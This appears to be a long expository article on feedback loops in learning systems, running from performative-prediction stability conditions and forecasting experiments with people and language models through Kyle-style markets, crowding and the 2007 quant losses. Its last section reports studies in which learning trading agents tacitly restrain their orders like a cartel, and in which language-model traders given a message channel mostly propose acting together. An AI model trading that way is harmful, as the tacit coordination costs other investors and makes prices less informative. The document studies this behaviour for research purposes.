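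Narang's condition leads to the same conclusions here, with values of 0.97 for seven learners and 1.12 for eight. The two conditions lead to different conclusions when influence is sparse. For example, suppose nine learners form a ring and each is affected only by the one before it, with a coupling of 0.5. The single-number condition gives 1.5, which does not guarantee convergence, but the spectral radius is 0.5, which guarantees fast convergence.

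Adding learners strengthens the feedback when their effects on the outcome add up, as when traders crowd into the same position and each trade moves the price further. If the outcome depends on the *average* forecast, each new learner dilutes the influence of the others and the radius stays the same.

### What happens above the threshold

A spectral radius above 1 suggests instability but doesn't prove it, because the matrix records the size of each effect but not its direction. Suppose a one-unit increase in learner A's forecast raises both A's and B's labels by 0.6, while a one-unit increase in B's forecast lowers both by 0.6. The spectral radius is 1.2, but after one round of retraining the two learners make the same error, so their effects cancel and both forecasts are exactly right after the second round.

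The eight learners with equal positive coupling do diverge under retraining, but this doesn't show that they can't learn. Suppose each label is 1 plus 0.15 times the sum of the other seven forecasts. If all eight learners forecast −20, every label is 1 − 21 = −20 and every forecast is correct. Retraining moves the forecasts away from this point, but learners that had worked out the rule could forecast −20 directly.

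Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore constructed systems in which no learner can work out the equilibrium quickly. The radius is 1 + δ, and a hidden coin toss determines which of two equilibria is the real one. As δ gets smaller, the two equilibria lie further apart and the observations get noisier. For roughly the first 1/(2δ) rounds, every method of guessing the coin toss is wrong at least three times in eight. Each wrong guess adds at least a fixed amount to the excess loss, so the total grows in proportion to time.

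This rules out any guarantee that covers every system with a radius above 1, but it doesn't show that every such system is unlearnable. The eight learners above are outside the constructed family, because learners in that family also affect their own data. The result also holds only for a limited time, which is ten rounds at a radius of 1.05, and after that the learners may have seen enough data to tell the equilibria apart. The noise is part of the construction too. Mahrous and Di Pietro state the result for decentralized learners, each of which sees only its own data, but their proof also covers a single learner that sees everything, so sharing data would not help the learners in these systems.

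Applying the threshold to real systems will be hard. Each entry in the matrix describes how one learner's training would have changed if another learner had deployed a different model, and a shock that affects both learners at once can look like one influencing the other. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated a hundred artificial learners, and they leave to future work whether estimated values predict instability in practice.

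They do suggest ways to get back below the threshold. One is to penalize each learner for moving away from a fixed reference model, which adds curvature to its loss. Raising the curvature of all eight learners by a tenth this way lowers the radius from 1.05 to 0.95, but it also changes what they minimize and usually the equilibrium they reach. Another is to move only part of the way to the new best fit, which works well against overshooting. If the coupling were negative, a shared error of 1 would become −1.05 after full retraining but only −0.025 after moving halfway. With positive coupling, moving halfway still increases the error from 1 to 1.025.

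Large steps can also produce chaos rather than steady growth. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several learners that predict the same outcome. In the settings they analyse, cautious updates lead to a stable and optimal result from any starting point, while more aggressive updates can cause instability and then chaos in the mathematical sense: the process follows fixed rules without randomness, yet from many starting points it never settles into a repeating pattern. An engineer watching such a system would see prediction errors that look like noise, and might well respond by retraining more aggressively.

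### Learning from the whole past

All of these results concern learners that retrain on the newest data. A learner that keeps its old data behaves very differently. On the road that alternately fills and empties, a model that forecasts the average of all past days would predict 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. The forecasts converge, but the road is still either full or empty every day, so each forecast is wrong by about half, and no constant forecast would do better.

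Farina and Perdomo turn this into a general theorem that places no limit on sensitivity and allows sudden jumps. The theorem relies on *regret*, a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever data arrive. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, is no-regret for convex (bowl-shaped) losses if its steps shrink at the right rate. Retraining on all past data is no-regret for losses with enough curvature.

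A no-regret algorithm deploys a series of models, and picking among them at random gives a mixture. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable up to an error equal to the average regret, meaning that on the data the mixture produces, no single model would have a loss lower than the mixture's by more than that error. The proof is short because no-regret algorithms already handle an opponent that chooses the data after seeing the model, and a population that reacts to the model is a milder case of this.

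The theorem also covers multiple learners. If each runs a no-regret algorithm on its own bounded losses, the record of their joint play is stable for each of them, regardless of how many there are or how strongly they interact. The theorem would apply to the eight coupled learners if their forecasts had upper and lower limits.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It allows the models to keep changing, and it compares each alternative on data that the deployed models produced rather than on the data the alternative would have produced. The online course that tells everybody "50%" fully satisfies it.

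Economists reached some of the same conclusions decades earlier, when they asked whether people could learn to form the accurate expectations that economic theory assumed. In *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, Marcet and Sargent (1989) model people who use least squares to re-estimate the rule they believe the economy follows as data come in. The rule the economy actually follows depends on those beliefs. Marcet and Sargent show that a differential equation determines whether the two rules converge.

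A one-number version shows how this works. Let the price be m + αF plus noise, where F is the average forecast, and let everyone forecast the average of past prices, a. The next price will then be m + αa on average. Each new observation pulls a towards that value by a smaller and smaller step, so in the long run a follows the equation

da/dτ = m + αa − a.

This settles at m/(1 − α) whenever α is below 1. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja later developed the test, called expectational stability, into a general method.

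The condition has no lower limit on α, whereas retraining on the latest price alone requires α to be between −1 and 1. With α = −1.5, an initial error of 1 grows to −1.5, 2.25 and −3.4 if forecasters use only the latest price. If they average all the prices, counting their first guess as one of them, it shrinks to −0.25, −0.04 and −0.02. Averaging therefore keeps overshooting from preventing convergence, but it can be very slow when feedback is positive. With α = 0.95, forecasters who use only the latest price remove over 90% of their initial error in 50 rounds, while those who average all the prices still have 72% of it after a thousand.

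Such a model could look settled for years while still far from the value it will eventually reach. Even at that value, performative stability is a weaker condition than the economists' equilibrium. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* explains that the perceived and actual rules coincide in a rational expectations equilibrium. A performatively stable model only has to be the best of the available models, which may all be poor.

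### Paying people to predict their own average

People do not retrain like either kind of learner, so economists have tested what people do instead. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment run at the University of Amsterdam in February 2003. In it, 78 people, mostly students, worked in 13 groups of six and forecast a price for 50 rounds. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the formula that turned their group's average forecast F into the price.

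Six groups faced negative feedback, as in a market for a crop, where farmers who expect a high price grow more and so drive the price down:

price = (20/21)(123 − F) + noise.

Seven groups faced positive feedback, as in a market for shares, where investors who expect a high price buy more:

price = (20/21)(F + 3) + noise.

The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In both markets the self-consistent price, which economists call the fundamental price, is 60. The feedback is also equally strong in both, at 20/21, or about 0.95. Because the price depends on the average forecast, this is also the spectral radius for a group of any size. Forecasters who repeated the last price would approach 60 at the same rate in either market.

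Under negative feedback, prices swung widely for a few rounds and then stayed close to 60, in most groups well before the tenth round. Under positive feedback, the six participants in a group usually agreed after a single round, but on the wrong price. In some of these groups the price drifted slowly above and below 60, and in a couple it stayed above 60 without clearly approaching it. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) describes rapid convergence under negative feedback and persistent bubbles and crashes under positive feedback as typical of such experiments.

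Yet participants in both markets earned close to the maximum because of how their forecasts were paid. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, worth half a euro, and the payment fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7. If all six participants forecast 70, the price under positive feedback is 69.5 and each of them earns 1,294 points. Under negative feedback the price is 50.5 and they earn nothing. Participants in the positive-feedback market are therefore paid almost in full for agreeing on a price about ten points too high, and have very little reason to correct it. A learner trained on the same score would have an equally weak gradient towards the correct price of 60.

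People also follow trends when this is rewarded. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that participants in the positive-feedback markets added on average 0.67 of the latest price change to their forecasts, compared with zero in the negative-feedback markets. The convergence theorems above don't cover trend-following, because a trend-follower goes beyond the best fit to the latest data.

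The harm from trend-following depends on timing. In the Amsterdam market, the price would still settle at 60, after long swings, if people forecast the last price plus the full last change. In a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues, participants had to forecast the next price before they knew the current one. Extending a trend across that gap means adding the last change twice, which makes any deviation from 60 eventually grow by about 80% a round. Five of the six groups produced bubbles, and the price peaked at around 790 on average. The experimenters had capped forecasts at 1,000.

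The strength of the feedback also matters. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?* (Evans, Hommes and colleagues) shows in theory that when traders plan over longer horizons, today's price depends less on their forecasts and should be less volatile. The paper's laboratory results for short-horizon markets fit the theory.

### Language models in the same markets

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reran the Amsterdam experiment in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. Six copies of a model forecast for 50 rounds, with instructions close to the originals. The models were not trained between rounds. They adapted only through the price history and their own last few answers, which were included in their prompts.

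| Forecasters | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | Near 60 within about 10 rounds | Slow swings around 60, or a price somewhat above it |
| GPT-4 | Near 60 in 10–15 rounds | Settles quickly, slightly above 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | Near 60 in about 25 rounds | Large swings without settling |

These results are for models that could see their last three answers. When GPT-4 could see only its latest answer, it failed to converge in either market. The copies also differed from one another less than people do. In one GPT-3.5 bubble, the turning point came when one copy forecast a price 2.5 below its previous forecast, even though its written reasoning was that the price would rise further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the drop to the randomness in the model's output.

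Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in the more explosive 2008 design. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. In markets of six copies of one model, five of the models produced bubbles. With three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, the price stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

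The bubbles came from models of intermediate ability. The weakest models didn't extrapolate enough to start one, and the strongest calculated the fundamental price. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B produced a bubble every time with step-by-step reasoning switched on and never with it switched off.

Tests of one model at a time were a poor predictor of how mixed markets would behave. Saxena and colleagues combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. About half of 50 runs that differed only in their random seeds had bubbles, some of which came after 25 calm rounds. Prices rose higher than they could have if Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, so at least one of them must have raised its forecast.

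Saxena and colleagues placed GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash in separate markets, each with five copies of Qwen3-14B, to see how they adapt. Both began by forecasting the fundamental price of 60, but stopped because that forecast earns nothing while the other forecasters are driving the price into the hundreds. GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted to following the trend and earned 320 points a round. Gemini-3-Flash started to predict what the other forecasters would predict, much like an entrant in Keynes's contest, and earned 536. GPT-5 Mini's more cautious strategy dampened the price swings, while Gemini-3-Flash's made the bubbles shorter and sharper.

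## What does a learner rewarded with trading profit have to predict?

In real markets, traders' orders move prices, whereas a formula set them in the Amsterdam experiments. A trader profits only by buying a share for less than its later price or selling it for more. A learner trained on this profit may discover facts about companies or about other traders, depending on how orders move prices and how long the learner holds what it buys.

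### How orders become a price

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who quotes two prices: an ask, at which the dealer will sell one share, and a bid, at which the dealer will buy one. Some customers are insiders who know what the share is worth. Others trade for unrelated reasons, such as losing a job. The dealer can't tell them apart, so it loses money to the insiders and has to recover it from everyone else. The ask is therefore above the bid even if the dealer has no costs and makes no profit.

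In their example, a share is worth either 1 or 11. Suppose that the two values are equally likely, so that the share is worth 6 on average. One customer in five is an insider, and the rest buy or sell with equal probability whatever the price. If the ask is A, the dealer loses 11 − A when an insider buys, which happens with probability 0.1. The dealer gains A − 6 on average when anyone else buys, which happens with probability 0.4. The dealer breaks even when

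0.1(11 − A) = 0.4(A − 6),

which gives an ask of 7. The same reasoning gives a bid of 5.

Now a customer buys. The chance of a purchase was 60% if the share is worth 11 (every insider and half of the others) and 40% if it is worth 1. The purchase therefore raises the odds of the high value from 1:1 to 1.5:1, and the expected value from 6 to 7. The customer paid 7, because the dealer had already allowed for what a purchase would reveal. The dealer then offers to buy at 6 and sell at 7.92. A learner that copies the last customer would pay 7.92 for a share worth 7 on average.

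If purchases keep outnumbering sales, the price approaches 11. An insider who buys first gains 4, while one who buys when purchases already outnumber sales by ten gains about 0.11. Glosten and Milgrom also show that if there are too many insiders and the other customers can refuse a bad price, the dealer may find no quotes that break even. Trading then stops, so no more information reaches the price.

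Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, lets the size of an order vary. A single insider knows the share's true value v and chooses how many shares, x, to buy. Noise traders, who know nothing about v, place a random total order u. Market makers see only the sum x + u and set the price equal to their best estimate of v. In equilibrium the price follows a straight line,

price = p₀ + λ(x + u),

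where p₀ is the expected value before trading and λ is the price impact of one share.

The insider expects to earn (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is highest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway to v. Buying more would raise the price of the whole order by too much. Market makers allow for this behaviour, and their price is the best estimate of v only if

λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ),

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the share's value and σᵤ that of the noise traders' orders. Orders move the price more when the insider is likely to know something important, and less when there is a lot of noise trading to hide in.

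For example, if p₀ is 100, σᵥ is 10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares, then λ is 0.005, so net purchases of 1,000 shares raise the price by 5. An insider who knows that the share is worth 110 buys 1,000 shares, pays 105 per share on average and expects a profit of 5,000. One round of trading halves the market makers' uncertainty about v, measured as variance. In Kyle's version with continuous trading, the price reflects all of the insider's information by the end.

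### Being right is not enough

In both models a trader earns the difference between value and price, so information already reflected in the price earns it nothing. Suppose shares of some kind sell for 10 and turn out to be worth 11 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise. A learner that always predicts 11 is right 90% of the time, but buying on that prediction earns nothing on average, because nine gains of 1 cancel one loss of 9. A learner that recognizes only half of the bad shares, and makes no prediction about the rest, can sell each one it recognizes for a gain of 9, which averages 0.45 per share examined, before trading costs.

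Knowledge also becomes less profitable when somebody else acquires it, even if the forecast is just as accurate. If two learners in the Kyle example both know that the share is worth 110, and each buys 1,000 shares as if it were alone, the price rises to 110 and neither makes a profit. If they adjust to each other while λ stays the same, each buys 667 shares and together they expect to make 4,444, less than one would have made alone.

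A learner's profit can also rise because other people trade more carelessly, even if the learner has learned nothing new. Kyle's insider expects to make σᵥσᵤ/2 before knowing v, so doubling σᵤ, the standard deviation of noise trading, doubles the expected profit from the same knowledge.

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that machine-learning researchers usually treat the market as a fixed background, although its rules for paying traders set the reward from which a trading agent learns. It cites Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but that these returns became less predictable as more people adopted language models. We would expect this from Kyle's model, because the price reflects the language models' reading of the news sooner when more traders use it.

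Profitable information may also be of little use to anyone but the trader. Chen and colleagues repeat the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 point that trading early on facts that will soon be public anyway brings private profit but little social value. A learner that reads an earnings report one second before its rivals can make a lot of money, but the public only gets an accurate price one second sooner. Uncovering a fraud that nobody would otherwise have found is worth far more to the public, but it may take a year and earn the learner no more.

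### Can traders herd when the price moves?

The cascades described earlier began because the cost of adopting never changed. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that a flexible price prevents this kind of herding when traders are uncertain only about how a piece of news affects an asset's value.

In a simple example, an asset is worth 1 if the news is good and 0 if it is bad, and each trader has a private signal that is right two times in three. Without a dealer's spread, the price is the public's probability that the news is good. After two purchases that reflect favourable signals, the odds of good news are 4 to 1 and the price is 0.80. A third trader with an unfavourable signal puts the odds at 2 to 1 and the value at 0.67, which is below the price, so they sell. In the queue without prices, this person would have followed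 the others. An unfavourable signal always puts a trader's estimate below the public's, so every trade reveals the trader's signal and no cascade can start.

Herding returns when the dealer is also uncertain whether there is any news. Suppose the asset is worth 0.5 if nothing has happened. The dealer thinks there is a 10% chance that something has, in which case the asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. If nothing has happened, customers buy and sell at random. If something has, they all know it and have signals of the same quality as before. After two purchases in a row, the dealer thinks they are most likely a coincidence, so the price rises only to 0.53. But the third customer knows that something has happened, so takes the two purchases as strong evidence of good news. Even with an unfavourable signal, this customer values the asset at 0.67 and buys.

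The herd in this example does little harm. Its purchases gradually persuade the dealer that there is news. After a few of them the price passes 0.67, and traders with unfavourable signals go back to selling. Avery and Zemsky find more generally that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades made during herding. Prices can be badly wrong for a while if there is a third uncertainty, about how good the traders' information is, because a run of purchases by badly informed followers can then look like one by well-informed traders.

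A learner can therefore profit from following earlier trades only if it knows something about them that the dealer doesn't. Trading data alone will rarely show whether a trader is following earlier trades. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2015) criticize earlier empirical studies for treating any cluster of similar trades as herding. Ten funds that sell a share after the same bad earnings report also form a cluster, even if none is following another.

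### Learning what others will soon learn

Kyle's insider eventually receives the share's true value, but many traders have to sell long before then. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1992) shows that traders with such short horizons may study the same information as everyone else, whereas traders who can hold an asset forever try to learn what others don't know.

Suppose a share trades at 100. The company is waiting for a patent ruling and changing how its factory works, and each will raise or lower the share's eventual value by 10. Neither outcome will be public for a year. A fund has time to research one of them and must close its position on Friday.

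If many other funds are researching the patent and will place their orders on Thursday, a fund that works out on Wednesday that the ruling will be favourable can buy at about 100 and sell on Friday at nearly 110. A fund that learns that the factory is doing well is just as right about the company, but the price has not moved by Friday because no other fund has studied the factory. So every fund studies the patent. If the others were all studying the factory, studying the factory would be more profitable. Froot and colleagues find that several such equilibria can exist, and that speculators may even choose to study information completely unrelated to the asset's value.

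A pattern in a price chart could serve as such information. If enough traders buy when they see it, whoever sees it first can sell to the rest at a higher price. This works only if orders keep moving the price, which they will as long as market makers can't distinguish the chart-readers from people who know something about the company. If market makers knew an order came from a chart-reader, they would have no reason to change their price.

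A learner's developer chooses its horizon. If the reward is each day's change in the market value of its holdings, the learner has to predict what other traders will do by the next day, as Keynes's short-term investors do. If the reward comes only when the asset pays out, the patent and the factory are equally worth studying. But rewards that arrive after a year give the learner few training examples, and many other things will have affected each reward, so developers have a strong practical reason to choose the short horizon.

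### Ten funds with the same trade

In the patent example, a fund gains when others learn the same thing after it does, but funds that learn it at the same time compete. Buyers who take turns, like the six in the earlier crowding example, can see from the price when no profit is left, but funds that choose their positions simultaneously can't. *Penalize the Common Trade* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case with learned trading systems in mind. It starts from the premise that two funds can use quite different models and still place almost the same trade, because the models learned from similar data with similar objectives.

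In their game, N funds see the same signal. It promises a return of a for each unit a fund holds, before anyone's trades affect the price. Every unit that any fund holds then lowers the return on all units by L, which combines price impact with the losses to be expected if the funds later have to sell. A fund that holds x also bears a cost of risk equal to hx²/2. If the other funds hold Q₋ between them, its payoff is

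ax − Lx(x + Q₋) − hx²/2.

The best x for the fund is where the slope of this payoff is zero:

a − (2L + h)x − LQ₋ = 0.

All the funds are alike, so Q₋ = (N − 1)x, and therefore

x = a/(h + L(N + 1)).

To find the position that is best for the funds as a group, multiply the payoff by N and maximize it with everyone holding the same x. The answer is

x = a/(h + 2LN),

which is smaller whenever there are at least two funds. Benhamou and colleagues work through ten funds with a and h equal to 1 and L equal to 0.1. Each fund holds 1/2.1, or 0.476, when 1/3, or 0.333, would be best for the group. The differences add up to 1.43 units across the ten funds, and the group's total payoff is 1.36 instead of 1.67.

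As the number of funds N increases, each fund's excess shrinks, so a fund that checked its own position would find almost nothing wrong with it. But their combined excess grows, and their joint position approaches a/L, which is 10 units in this example and twice what would be best for them.

The excess arises because each fund ignores what its position costs the others. That cost is LxQ₋: every unit it holds takes L from the return on each of their Q₋ units. If each fund has to pay a charge of exactly this amount, its best choice satisfies

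a − (2L + h)x − 2LQ₋ = 0,

and substituting (N − 1)x for Q₋ gives a/(h + 2LN), the group's best position. Benhamou and colleagues prove that the same charge also works when funds have different beliefs and different costs of risk. A fund whose trade nobody shares pays nothing, whereas an ordinary penalty on large positions would also discourage a fund that had found something new.

In the example, each fund would pay a charge of 0.10 out of a payoff of 0.167. That leaves it with 0.067, about half of the 0.136 it gets when the funds overcrowd and there is no charge. The funds are better off only if they get the money back in a way that doesn't depend on their positions. Whoever sets the charge must also know every fund's position and how far trades move the price.

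A more basic objection is that "best for the group" refers only to the funds. If L were entirely price impact, the charge would make ten competitors trade like a cartel, and part of their gain would come from the people on the other side of their trades. Smaller orders would also bring less information into the price, as in Kyle's model. The case for a charge is stronger if much of L represents forced sales, which can do damage well beyond the funds.

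### When the funds learn from returns they have affected

The game becomes a feedback loop if funds adjust their positions in response to recent returns. Suppose each of N funds buys g more units for every unit by which the last return exceeded its usual level. Together they buy Ng more units, which lowers the next return by λNg, where λ is the price-impact part of L. Each round therefore multiplies a deviation from the usual return by −λNg, so returns settle down only if λNg is below 1.

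If λ is 0.1 and g is 0.8, the product is 0.8 with ten funds and 1.2 with fifteen. With fifteen, a return that is 1 unit too high leads to one that is 1.2 units too low, then one that is 1.44 units too high, and so on. As with the coupled learners in the previous section, the individual funds have not changed. Benhamou and colleagues show that a penalty on the funds' joint position can restore stability. A penalty of c/2 times the square of that position divides the multiplier by 1 + cN, so with fifteen funds any c above 0.2/15, or about 0.013, is enough.

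The model's returns swing back and forth because purchases after a good return make the next one worse. In a crash, by contrast, losses lead to sales, which cause further losses for everyone who still holds the asset. The model's threshold therefore shows how too many similar learners can cause instability, but a regulator can't use it to measure how close a real market is to a crash.

Benhamou and colleagues also tried a simple penalty of this kind on historical data for ten exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares, bonds or commodities that trade like a single share). The data cover 760 weeks from January 2012 to July 2026. The basic strategy held the three funds that had risen most over the past year. The modified strategy penalized any fund whose price had moved strongly with the main common pattern in the previous two years' returns. The results below are after trading costs.

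| | Basic strategy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum drawdown (largest fall from a peak) | 23.6% | 14.1% |
| Annual return | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Volatility | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Sharpe ratio (return above cash, relative to volatility) | 0.664 | 0.667 |

Taking less risk does not fully explain the smaller drawdown. When Benhamou and colleagues scaled down the basic strategy to about the same volatility, its drawdown was still 19.9%. When they shuffled the penalties among the ten funds at random, the median drawdown was 24.9%. But 14 years contain few crashes, and the 95% interval for the improvement, −3.3 to 18.4 percentage points, includes zero. They also chose the strength of the penalty while developing the strategy, and a stronger penalty did worse. The improvement disappeared when they left out the gold fund.

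Even a precise estimate would not show that AI systems had crowded into the same trades. The basic strategy was a one-line rule, the data don't record who held what, and interest-rate news can make prices move together without any crowding. Benhamou and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing whether the common pattern in returns matches the holdings that investment funds disclose.

### The quant losses of August 2007

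A well-documented case of crowding among model-driven funds predates modern AI. From 6 to 9 August 2007, some of the world's most successful hedge funds reported record losses. Most were "market-neutral" quantitative funds, which use statistical models to buy some shares and bet against others, so that a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. One Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", as quoted in Khandani and Lo's first study of the episode. The broader share market had no comparable fall.

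Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses in another market. These sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned, and the large funds raised the prices of shares they had all bet against by buying them back. The similar funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

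Fund positions are secret, so Khandani and Lo (2008) tested this indirectly in a follow-up paper. They built five portfolios of the kind that quantitative funds were likely to hold. Each held the top tenth of about 1,500 American companies, ranked by a well-known measure such as book value relative to share price, and bet against the bottom tenth. If funds were unwinding such portfolios, trading should have been unusually heavy in companies near the top or bottom of the rankings, and it was. Before July, the rankings had never explained more than 5% of the differences in trading activity between companies on a five-day average. In early August they explained over 10%.

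Price movements fitted the same account. The portfolios based on value measures began to lose money in July, and those based on momentum fell sharply on 8 and 9 August. Then, on Friday 10 August, all five portfolios recovered nearly everything they had lost that week. Prices that forced sales had pushed out of line could recover that quickly once the sales stopped, but bad news about the companies was unlikely to reverse in a day.

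Many funds couldn't benefit from the recovery because they had borrowed heavily. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund with 8-to-1 leverage in the book-value portfolio would have lost 24% between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August. A fund that cut its positions at that point made a temporary loss permanent, and its sales added to others' losses.

Market makers seem to have made matters worse by withdrawing. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that, much like a market maker, buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen. The strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost money during it. They infer that firms trading this way withdrew capital from 8 August, which in Kyle's terms means that λ rose just as funds were trying to sell.

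Khandani and Lo call their account speculative and tentative, and they can't identify the fund that sold first. The reversal on Friday and the trading in extreme-ranked shares make forced selling by far the most plausible explanation, but this evidence doesn't show how many funds held the same positions or why. Matthew Rothman, an analyst whose reports they cite, concluded that the funds' risk models had not accounted for "quant managers/models becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

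Khandani and Lo think the trouble most likely began outside the share market, when American mortgage investments were losing value. A fund could have valued all 1,500 companies correctly and still lost a fifth of its money that week. To avoid the loss, its model would have had to predict that another investor with nearly the same portfolio was about to run short of cash.

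## Do AI traders herd, collude or manipulate in experiments?

Khandani and Lo had to infer forced selling from prices and trading volumes. In a simulated market, researchers set the asset's value, record what each trader knows, and can rerun the same day with one trader acting differently. Some of the AI traders learned by trial and error from their own profits. Most were language models that were only given a prompt describing the market and were not trained on the results of their trades.

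### Learners that trade too little

In the Kyle example above, two insiders who knew that a share was worth 110 each bought 667 shares and expected to make 4,444 in total. If each bought only 500, they would expect to make 5,000 in total, because smaller orders move the price less. But either insider could then raise its own expected profit from 2,500 to 2,813 by buying 750 shares, which would cut the other's to 1,875. Economists would expect the insiders to stop limiting their orders unless each would punish the other for buying more.

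Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning algorithms arrive at this restraint on their own. Their traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each trader keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every action in every situation, updates the estimate for the action it has just taken, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The study mainly adds to Kyle's market a group of investors who buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, regardless of the news. The market maker also considers the cost of holding shares, so these investors' demand can keep the price away from the best estimate of the asset's value.

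In a wide range of markets, the learners earned more than they would have under competition, without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. Dou and colleagues found two separate causes.

When there is little noise trading and the investors who ignore news are a large part of the market, the learners adopt *price-trigger strategies*. Each trader holds back as long as the price stays near the level expected when they all hold back. A price far from that level suggests that somebody has traded harder, and the others respond by trading aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. This works only if deviations show clearly in the price and informed trades move the price little enough to leave a profit worth protecting. Dou and colleagues prove that these conditions can't both hold when noise trading is heavy or prices are efficient, so even perfectly rational traders could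 not sustain the arrangement in such markets.

The learners still make extra profits in those markets, because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a small order always earns 4, while a large one earns either 15 or −5, depending on the noise traders, and 5 on average. A learner starts with the correct estimates and moves each estimate a fifth of the way towards every new result. One loss on a large order lowers its estimate from 5 to 3, so the learner switches to small orders and no longer gets the results that would correct the estimate. A win only delays this switch. It raises the estimate to 7, but the learner then keeps placing large orders, and two losses in a row bring the estimate down to 2.7. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning bias. If the learner moved its estimate by a hundredth instead of a fifth, one loss would lower it only to 4.9, and the learner would keep placing large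 orders. In the simulations too, the extra profits grow when the algorithms forget old results faster.

| | Price-trigger strategies | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it occurs | Little noise trading and inefficient prices | Heavy noise trading or efficient prices |
| What keeps orders small | The threat of aggressive trading by others | Estimates for large orders that are too low |
| Effect of less noise trading | Larger extra profits | Smaller extra profits |
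| Effect of giving future profits more weight | Larger extra profits | Little change |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

Both mechanisms make the market less liquid and its prices less informative. In the Kyle example, traders who compete buy 1,333 shares in total and move the average price to 106.67. If they buy only 1,000, the average price is 105, further from the true value of 110. The learners trade less than they would if they competed, which harms everyone else, whereas the ten funds in the crowding example described earlier traded more than was good for them as a group.

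Dou and colleagues gave all their traders identical algorithms, which makes both outcomes easier to reach. A trader with a better algorithm could profit from the others' cautious trading, but the researchers doubt that anyone would adopt one, since rivals would upgrade too until little profit remained. That argument seems weak, because the first trader to upgrade would earn more until the others caught up, and where the learning bias causes the cautious trading, the others wouldn't punish the upgrade.

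### Is anyone enforcing a cartel?

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion", because colluding means having a secret agreement and the paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent".

The objection matters in law, because competition law is aimed at agreements between people. It also fits the learning bias, where no trader is responding to any other. But profits are higher and prices less informative whatever we call the behavior, and under price-trigger strategies a member who cheats gets punished, which economists consider essential to a cartel.

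Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment directly. They copy a running market, force one trader in the copy to deviate for a single round, keep the random draws the same, and compare how its rival behaves in the two markets. A cartel requires the rival to respond aggressively enough to make deviating unprofitable.

In a Kyle market, Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel's. When Tran and Yu forced one learner to trade more aggressively, its rival did not react, and the deviating learner gained 23% of a round's competitive profit. Learners that optimized only the current round's profit, so that later punishment could not deter them, traded even less aggressively. The restraint came from over-pruning, which disappeared when the learners also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken. With much less noise trading,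 rivals did react, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. Tran and Yu's market has no investors who ignore news, so Dou and colleagues would not expect price-trigger strategies in it either. The test therefore supports Dou and colleagues' account of the learning bias but does not show how common price-trigger strategies are in other markets.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models on trading profit by having them trade against copies of themselves. One, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order a number of units equal to the asset value given in its prompt. Competitive traders in that market would order 1.41 times the value and a cartel 1.06 times, so the model's orders looked like a cartel's, and it earned 1.15 times the competitive profit. But it traded the same way with no rival present, and it didn't respond at all when a rival deviated. In a market with half as much noise trading,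 competitive traders would order only 0.71 times the value, so the same orders would look unusually aggressive.

Language models given only a prompt, including GPT-5.5, earned no more than competitive profits, and none punished deviations unless told to. When Qwen3-8B traders could send each other one message a round, about four in five messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened another or responded to a deviation.

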